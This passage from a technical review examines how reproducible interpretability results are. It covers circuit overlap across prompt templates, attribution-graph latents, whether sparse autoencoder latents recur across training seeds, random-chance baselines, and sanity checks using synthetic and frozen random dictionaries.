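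### When the wording changes the circuit

Wu and colleagues also built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small on verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost no edges in common across groups. Circuits depended on the template in the other tasks too. Wu and colleagues argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

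This seems to contradict the average overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of Méloux and colleagues' study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but in the 2026 version paraphrasing gives the highest average overlap of the three tests.

The results could conflict because Méloux and colleagues average edge scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, while the template comparison uses circuits from single prompts. For example, a task might have two templates that rely on completely different edges. If every dataset contains both templates in equal numbers, the circuits from different runs will be almost identical, but circuits from two single prompts, one from each template, will have no edges in common.

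The clearest split between templates was also on verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. The templates for that task differ in more than wording. In "The book from the shelves", the noun that decides the verb comes early, so the model has to carry information about it to the end of the text, whereas in "The teachers the parent" that noun is the last word. A model could reasonably use different edges in the two cases, although it isn't clear that this separates the two groups of templates.

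Circuit size may also matter. The Llama circuits in the settings table mostly have around ten edges, while the single-prompt circuits for GPT-2 small have hundreds. Ten high-scoring edges could recur across wordings even if most of the next few hundred do not.

These differences make the two results compatible, but neither study tests the explanation. A direct test would be to build one averaged circuit per template, using the same method and number of edges, and compare them. If they overlap about as much as circuits built from two samples of the same template, that would suggest the split comes mostly from using single prompts. Overlap near zero would confirm that the model handles the templates differently.

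Wu and colleagues give one example of why this matters for model editing. They took circuits from two verb-agreement prompts, one beginning "The senators like to watch television" and the other "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164 of them, for a Jaccard index of 0.126. About 17 shared edges would be expected by chance. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. With the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the wrong form by 0.22. Transfer worked better in the other direction, where the second prompt's circuit favoured the right form on the first prompt by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. This is a single pair, so it doesn't show how often transfer fails.

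Single-prompt circuits are also hard to check for faithfulness. The usual score divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so it becomes extreme when the full model's effect is close to zero. For one prompt, the distance from a perfect score was 0.27 with 31 edges but about 80 for some larger circuits. Wu and colleagues show that such values are mostly due to the small denominator rather than to missing important edges. They recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing.

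Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights use the same circuit for all templates. The tasks came from Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. With circuits of about 5.2% of all edges, the average Jaccard index between prompts from different templates was 0.21 to 0.45 across the models and tasks. They call this overlap low, but random circuits of that size would score about 0.03. On Kuncheva's index, the range is roughly 0.32 to 0.60, well above the near-zero overlap in GPT-2.

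Ordinary dense models had about as much overlap as the sparse ones. Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between different tasks. A model with fewer non-zero weights may reuse the same edges for everything, so the greater overlap between templates is weak evidence that it has merged its circuits for one task.

### Attribution graphs with a fixed dictionary

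Researchers can also use the ordinary indices to compare attribution graphs, such as those that CIRCUS prunes, across prompts. The latents keep their identity as long as the transcoder stays the same, so researchers don't need to match them.

In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and grouped their latents by how they respond to related prompts. In one experiment, Birardi used five wordings of a question about each of 97 entities, such as US states and books, and reported the average Jaccard index between sets of latents in different parts of the network.

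| Domain | Pairs | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

The pair counts suggest that the table compares graphs for different entities, such as Texas and California. It would then show how much two questions of the same kind have in common, but Birardi presents the figures as evidence that latents are stable across wordings. There are exactly 1,225 ways to pair 50 states, and the other three counts match 21, 14 and 12 entities, which brings the total to 97. Five wordings of one question would give only ten pairs per entity.

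The results are still useful on this reading. Early layers share more latents than late ones in every domain, which fits Birardi's view that early layers process the form the questions share while late layers prepare a particular answer. The figures could also serve as a baseline. For example, an overlap of 0.50 between two wordings of the Texas question would be hardly more than the 0.465 between questions about two different states.

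The overlap is above chance in every domain (p < 0.001), but this is a weak test. The transcoder has about 2.5 million latents and a typical graph keeps 200 to 700, so two random selections would share almost nothing. Even if only 5,000 latents were available for a prompt, two random sets of 400 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.04. Differences in graph size can lower the index, since a graph with 200 latents and one with 700 cannot score above 0.29.

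Birardi also warns against judging from one example. The pair of prompts that inspired the work, about Dallas and Oakland, had more overlap than about 93% of the pairs of states. The averages across pairs were 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the figures first reported for that pair.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced graphs back from a concept instead of an output token. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. The graph shows which latents contributed to the probe's score on a given prompt. For each of four concepts, they picked the latents that best predicted the score and counted how often these appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. The selected latents appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent, and Palit and colleagues interpret them as a stable core shared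 by graphs that otherwise differ.

The selection of latents probably inflates this ratio. The predictor used only whether a latent was present in each graph, and a latent that appears in one or two graphs out of 100 can't predict much. Predictive latents will therefore tend to be common ones, even without a stable mechanism. The actual frequencies also vary widely:

- One sentiment latent appeared in 87 of the 100 graphs, but it responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews in general.
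- A latent that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in 71 graphs for the reasoning concept.
- The strongest toxicity latent appeared in about half the graphs.
- Three informative truthfulness latents appeared in only 14 to 21 graphs each.

At a threshold of 0.6, stability selection would keep the first two of these and drop the rest. The most frequent latent in this list is the least informative about its concept.

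Palit and colleagues also report a Jaccard index of about 0.9 between graphs for adjacent layers on the same prompt. Much of that overlap is expected, because both graphs trace back through nearly the same earlier layers. This comparison does not measure whether a graph would recur on another prompt, and they do not report the Jaccard index between two prompts for the same concept, which would. The average overlap between graphs for truthfulness and reasoning never exceeded 0.07, so the method does not return the same latents for every concept.

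## Experiments that retrain sparse autoencoders

Latents in separately trained SAEs have no common numbering, so researchers must match them before using any set index. Published estimates of the share of latents common to two SAEs range from under 2% to over 90%, and differences in the matching rule explain only part of this variation.

### Matching the latents

A latent's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and its encoder vector determines which activations switch it on. Most studies match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

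Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, even if another latent already has the same partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity when every latent can be used only once. Suppose two tiny SAEs, A and B, have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
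| A2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average cosine similarity of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average of 0.75. If a match needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds two shared latents and one-to-one matching finds one. Nearest-neighbour matching can therefore overcount shared latents, as some similarity-adjusted set measures do.

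Gerasimov and colleagues found that in practice the two methods gave almost identical sets of matched latents, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. Nearest-neighbour matching is much faster.

Another option is to match latents by when they fire. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) recorded each latent's average activation on 50,000 images and matched latents with similar records. On an image model, this ranked the tested methods in the same order as decoder matching. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a benchmark, still under review, that checks matches by removing latents or substituting one for another.

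Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

The 0.7 threshold is a convention. At that cosine, about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so two "shared" latents can still differ a good deal. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid a threshold by averaging. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

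PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents in each SAE, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder vectors of the i-th pair in the best one-to-one matching. The absolute value treats opposite directions as the same, which is questionable for SAEs because latent activations are never negative, so a latent that adds a direction can't replace one that subtracts it.

PW-MCC is an average, and many different distributions can produce a score of 0.80, so that score doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur. For one pair of SAEs, Song and colleagues report that about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58 and 8% were below 0.34. They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of paired latents were. The average was 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58. Decoder similarity therefore tracks similarity of meaning, though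 each average comes from just 20 pairs.

### What random directions would score

Two SAEs with random decoder vectors would still have a PW-MCC above zero, because each latent gets the best of thousands of candidates. In a space of m dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m. The largest of n such cosines is roughly

√(2 ln n / m)

With 16,384 latents and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, the formula gives 0.16, which is slightly too high. A more exact calculation gives 0.14, or 0.15 if opposite directions count as matches. One-to-one matching lowers the average a little further because no two latents can share a match.

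A cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above zero in 768 dimensions, so chance hardly affects counts of shared latents, but it does affect averages. Rescaling a PW-MCC of 0.80 as in Kuncheva's index gives (0.80 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 0.76. The correction is larger for small models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a model with only 128 dimensions, and the average nearest-neighbour similarity levelled off at 0.73. This was 2.44 times the random level, which was therefore about 0.30, so the rescaled score is 0.61.

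Real activations may raise the chance level because they don't spread evenly over all available dimensions. If the decoder vectors occupied only 100 of the 768 dimensions, random directions within those 100 would have a best-match similarity of nearly 0.4. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest such an effect. When their encoder and decoder matchings gave a latent different partners, the average similarity was still 0.33, about twice the level for random directions.

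Current baselines don't capture this. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares its matched similarity with that of two random dictionaries of the same size. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* randomly rotates one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its latents, and finds no match above 0.7. But a random rotation also moves the dictionary out of the region that both SAEs occupy. A stricter baseline would use random vectors with the same covariance as the real decoder vectors.

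### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose's strict rule gave the figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B, and 42% for two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Since the dictionaries in each pair have the same size, these percentages are Dice indices, equivalent to Jaccard indices of 0.18 and 0.27.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have had no counterpart. Some latents therefore recur often, while others almost never do.

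The share of recurring latents fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once. It was also lower in the earliest layers and the last one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, but a falling share can hide a rising number. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained SAEs of three sizes and counted the matches:

| Latents | Matched across seeds | Share |
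|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest SAE also had twice as many active latents as the others, which may account for some of the drop. It still had five times as many reproducible latents as the middle one. The largest SAE is therefore better for cataloguing recurring latents, but a latent picked at random from it is much less likely to recur.

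### The reappearance rate as a selection frequency

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They chose one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A latent's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95.

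This rate is a selection frequency, as an invented example with three anchor latents and four other SAEs shows. Each cell gives the highest cosine found and the resulting digit in the selection table:

| Run | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 → 1 | 0.74 → 1 | 0.31 → 0 |
| 2 | 0.93 → 1 | 0.66 → 0 | 0.28 → 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 → 1 | 0.71 → 1 | 0.35 → 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 → 1 | 0.69 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 |
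| Reappearance rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Latent 2 has a rate of 0.5 even though its best match barely changes from run to run. A latent near the threshold has the same problem as a gene near the cut-off of a top-70 list.

This table has columns only for the anchor's latents, so it omits any latent the anchor lacks, even one that recurs in all the other SAEs. Because part of the universe is missing, the table is unsuitable for Nogueira's Φ. The average of the column means is still useful as the share of the anchor's latents that a typical second SAE contains, which was about 0.75 in the GPT-2 experiment.

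Latents varied widely around that average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% reappeared in about 60% of runs on average.

With 95 comparisons, the standard error of the rate at which a latent reappears is at most 0.05. Studies with three seeds estimate this rate much less precisely. A latent with a true rate of 0.7 has a 49% chance of appearing in both of the other SAEs and being counted as stable.

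The average of 0.75 is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder and use dictionaries half the size. Both teams also fed the data to every SAE in the same order, so their experiments test only the effect of the starting weights. Changing the order as well would probably lower both figures.

### TopK against ReLU

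SAE designs differ in how they keep most latents inactive. Standard ReLU SAEs penalize the size of activations during training, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations for each token. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. TopK and a close variant were the most consistent of seven designs with 16,384 latents, and TopK had a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

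The choice of measure could explain part of this conflict. PW-MCC averages over every latent. Song and colleagues found that their standard SAE had many rarely active latents with poor matches, which lowered its average. A measure that excluded those latents might have favoured the ReLU design.

But Gerasimov and colleagues count every latent too, in dictionaries of the same size as those of Song and colleagues, and their results favour ReLU by a wide margin. These are four of their GPT-2 settings:

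| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Fewer than 1% of this ReLU SAE's latents are unstable, so it can't have the long tail of unmatched latents that Song and colleagues saw in theirs. Dictionary size can't explain the conflict between the two papers, and the measure alone probably doesn't either.

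The remaining possible explanations are the model and the training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens, twice as many as Song and colleagues, with an extra loss term that revives inactive latents. Both differences could reduce the number of rare latents. Poor tuning of the ReLU SAE is a less likely explanation, because Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to give the highest PW-MCC. Scoring the SAEs from both papers with both measures would help settle the question.

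The table also shows a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, though not a strict one. Letting TopK SAEs use more latents improves reconstruction but makes the latents less stable. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each latent, explain as much variance as TopK SAEs at the larger setting, with a third as many unstable latents.

An earlier version of the PW-MCC paper, *Position* by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), attributes the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs were TopK. The gap between 30% and 0.80 therefore doesn't show that switching to TopK solves the problem.

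The difference in results isn't purely due to the measure, either. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, similarity averaged 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 when they didn't. The overall average must lie between those values, so it was probably below 0.80 as well. Their dictionaries were twice as large and described the output of an MLP block, whereas Song and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

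### More training and more data

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE's latents have stabilized. In Liu's small model, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case, in which reconstruction appeared to have converged but decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of its random baseline.

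Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap when they varied the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule was:

| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
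| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is the TopK variant that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. Many other evaluation scores were close to the reference with much less training data. In one ReLU setting, the SAE trained on 5 million activations scored 0.993 for preserving the model's predictions, compared with 0.995 for the reference. So extra data makes latents more reproducible, even when it hardly improves the usual scores.

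Most BatchTopK latents at 5 million activations had a recognisable counterpart in the reference but pointed in a rather different direction. The latents' average decoder similarity to the reference was 0.45, while random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.08. For two thirds of the latents, the encoder and decoder matchings also gave the same counterpart.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues write both that they kept the number of training steps fixed and that they used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the full budget. If they did use each activation only once, the smaller runs had less training as well as less data.

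The SAEs also seem to have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, both latents have the same index number, which would be extremely unlikely with independent starting weights. Shared starting weights make latents easier to match, so the table probably overstates how much two independent runs would have in common.

The same clue appears in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which retrained SAEs with a different seed and data order. The average similarity between latents with the same number was 0.93, and more than 99.5% of latents had their best match at their own number, so both runs presumably started from one existing SAE. The experiment shows that the later stage of training is reproducible, but it provides little evidence about training from scratch. Gemma Scope is a public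 collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose raise the related concern that this common seed may explain some of the matches that earlier work found between latents in different layers of the collection.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

### Predicting which latents will recur

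Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so a predictor that needs less would be useful. One candidate is how often a latent fires. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent, but those two groups contained only 127 and 33 latents. Across the three frequency groups that held nearly all the others, the average rose only from 0.74 to 0.89.

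*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested six predictors of latent stability on Pythia-70M. It scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Firing frequency scored 0.61. Crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, was the best single predictor at 0.82. All six combined scored 0.87.

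Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They had reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while runs could vary more in a crowded region.

Two checks count against the possibility that crowded latents seem stable simply because another SAE is bound to have a latent nearby. When the researchers rotated the second dictionary at random and labelled the closest matches as stable, crowding predicted those labels no better than chance. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03.

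A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 when the researchers rescaled the predictors for that model, but without rescaling it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. All these scores exclude the hardest cases, which are latents that recurred in some but not all of the other seeds.

### Fewer latents through weight regularisation

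Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make the latents more stable by penalizing large weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use after training, the share that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also disabled about 90% of the dictionary. In the setting with 40 active latents, 16,384 latents were in use without it and 1,699 with it. If the percentages also apply in this setting, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

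The surviving latents were also better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output. The success rate was 13.0%, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. However, only 185 of the 300 sampled latents had a valid explanation and could be tested, versus all 300 without the penalty.

Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents in this experiment had a decoder match above 0.7. In the crowding experiment, which used the same model, layer and threshold, about 64% of latents matched in both other seeds. That experiment used a dictionary half the size and trained all its SAEs on the data in the same order, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training length or other settings also matter. A single stability figure for all Pythia-70M SAEs would therefore mean little.

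### A failure, or another choice of axes?

Paulo and Belrose take the unmatched latents as evidence that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations, rather than listing the features the model really uses. They think the training objective has many local optima and each seed leads to a different one. They also found that some unmatched latents had clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

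Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable, and that a useful division is more valuable if it is stable. They support the first claim with a uniqueness theorem. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents at a time, and neither can produce the same output from two different sets of k activations. With enough suitable data, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents.

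"Enough" means k × C(n, k)² data points, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. That is 940,800 for 16 latents with three active, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly, and those of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so real dictionaries could still be unique, though the theorem can't show that they are. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge to the same latents, but they assume the disputed point, that the best dictionary is unique.

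Gerasimov and colleagues offer a third view, that SAEs trained with different seeds represent the same region of activation space but along different axes. For example, if one SAE has latents along three perpendicular axes and another has a latent that points equally between them, that latent's cosine with each axis is 0.58. It therefore counts as unmatched, even though it lies within the space that the three latents span.

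Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared low-dimensional region could make latents unstable, using artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. This shows that such a region is enough to make latents unstable, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that the unstable latents of a language model arise in the same way.

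Their evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable latents of one SAE spanned nearly the same space as those of another. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked about equally well on the others, so unstable latents occupy a recognisable region.

That region is large, though. The effective dimension of the unstable latents, a measure of how many directions their vectors use, was about 60% of the 768 available, compared with 80% for stable latents. Two random subspaces of that size would each capture about 60% of the other. Some of the difference between stable and unstable latents may come from sample size, since there were about 8,500 stable latents and only 1,600 unstable ones, and a smaller set of vectors tends to have a lower effective dimension even if its directions are random.

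The unstable latents also seem to have little effect. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Explanations of the unstable latents were more often about surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation. However, the effects of removal are averages over all tokens, so a latent that matters a lot in a few rare contexts would look unimportant.

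The crowding paper argues against arbitrary axes because matched latents fire on the same tokens, but it tested only stable latents. The result shows that stable matches are genuine, but it doesn't show whether unstable latents are alternative axes or just poorly trained latents.

Both explanations probably apply to some latents. Unstable latents become less common early in training, which suggests that many of them are unfinished, but the 8% that remain after 10 billion tokens are harder to explain by too little training. A difference in axes between SAEs is a plausible but unproven explanation for those. Researchers could test it by checking whether a few latents in a second SAE can together reproduce an unstable latent's activations, and whether removing that group changes the model's output in the same way as removing the unstable latent.

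The cause matters less to someone who wants to label or steer with a single latent, because another run probably wouldn't contain that latent. One remedy is to keep only recurring latents, much as stability selection keeps recurring features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, although the training made some latents less reproducible.

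A latent can recur across runs without being correct. For example, the PW-MCC would be 1 if every run froze its decoder at the same random values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random decoders remain competitive on several standard evaluations.

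## Tests against known answers and random baselines

A high stability score means that a procedure keeps returning the same selection, which it can do without using the model. If someone draws 20 of 1,000 latents at random once and reports those 20 in every run, the Jaccard index, the Dice index, Kuncheva's index and Φ all equal 1.

The correction for chance doesn't catch this. It subtracts the overlap expected when every run makes a fresh random draw, which is 20²/1,000 = 0.4 latents. If every run repeats the same draw, the overlap is 20 and the corrected score is (20 − 0.4)/(20 − 0.4) = 1. Stability selection would also keep all 20 latents. Its original error bound assumes that the selector treats irrelevant items alike, and a reader can't tell from the selection table that this selector doesn't.

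A milder version of this problem has occurred with real data. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compared eight ways of choosing 100 genes to predict whether breast cancer would return. Two of them, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, gave more stable lists than random selection but slightly worse predictions. With the simplest classifier, the probability of ranking a patient who relapsed above one who did not was 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.62 for random genes. Those differences are too small to be significant, but the lists were clearly suspect because they barely depended on which patients had relapsed. Both methods favoured genes with low activity and a few extreme values, and the same genes had extreme values in most subsamples. Shuffling the patients' outcomes and rerunning the selection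 would reveal this problem, since the lists would hardly change.

### Synthetic data with a known dictionary

With synthetic data, researchers can compare stability with correctness directly. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space and made 50,000 data points, each a mixture of three of those directions. They trained SAEs on the points and measured recovery of the true dictionary by computing the PW-MCC between it and each SAE, instead of between two SAEs. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63. Over five seeds, agreement between runs rose along with recovery and ended at similar values, which supports using agreement as a substitute for recovery when the true dictionary is unknown.

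In eight dimensions, 16 random directions would score a little over 0.6 against the true ones, so the standard SAEs did hardly better than chance, and the gap between the designs is even larger than it looks. However, the test also suited TopK unusually well. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at a time, but here the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features, and k was set to three, the number active in every data point.

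Song and colleagues then changed the dictionary size while keeping k correct, now with eight active features:

| True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

SAEs with too many latents found the true features but agreed less with one another. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one true feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. The scoring also contributes, because recovery counts only the 80 best-matched latents while agreement counts all 160, so variation in the other 80 can lower agreement without lowering recovery.

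Both scores fell when there were too few latents, and these lower scores still overstate how well the method did. A repeat in 20 dimensions gave 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement, but random directions would score about 0.68 and 0.53. Rescaled as in Kuncheva's index, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, both results are about 0.2. Even a perfect recovery score would leave 720 of the 800 features undiscovered, because the score covers only as many features as there are latents, in this case 80.

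Agreement can also rise without any gain in recovery. When Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into 100 groups and drew each data point from a single group, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while recovery stayed near 0.74. They describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery. That fits their experiments but can't hold in general, because a random dictionary reused in every run has perfect agreement and chance-level recovery.

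*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder synthetic test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. The SAEs again had the right size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real activations, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

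The paper doesn't compare stability across seeds in this test, but BatchTopK failed here even though it was one of the two most consistent designs that Song and colleagues tested on Pythia-160M. A consistent design may therefore still learn incorrect latents. However, common latents also recur most often across seeds, so within one SAE the stable latents may well be the ones most likely to be correct.

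### Frozen random dictionaries

For real activations, the same paper compares trained SAEs with three kinds of SAE whose training it restricts:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** random encoder vectors fix what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

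The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment; guessing would be right half the time (0.50). Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. A language model also described each latent and used the description to predict when that latent would fire. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

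The paper's claim that its baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Its headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in about two thirds of the probing and editing comparisons. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its limit, a minimum cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction, leaves 36% of a vector's squared length free to change, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Still, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68. Training improves SAEs, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the latents are the model's own features, because largely random dictionaries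 reach most of the same score.

Frozen decoders that start from the same random numbers in every run have a PW-MCC of 1, because training doesn't change them. With new random numbers for each run, their PW-MCC would be only about 0.09. A shared start would also raise the PW-MCC of soft-frozen SAEs. Even if two of them learned entirely unrelated things, their matching latents would have a cosine of at least about 0.64.

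Some of the agreement between ordinary SAEs can arise in the same way. In one JumpReLU SAE, the cosine similarities between decoder vectors and their random starting values were still mostly near 0.8 after 10% of training, when reconstruction was already close to its final level. Stability tests therefore need new starting weights for each run.

Agreement across different starting weights may come from the text or the model's architecture rather than from what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, the latents' interpretability scores were close to those for trained models. The scores fell to roughly chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. The randomised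 models' latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, so the SAEs were probably picking up patterns in the text. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

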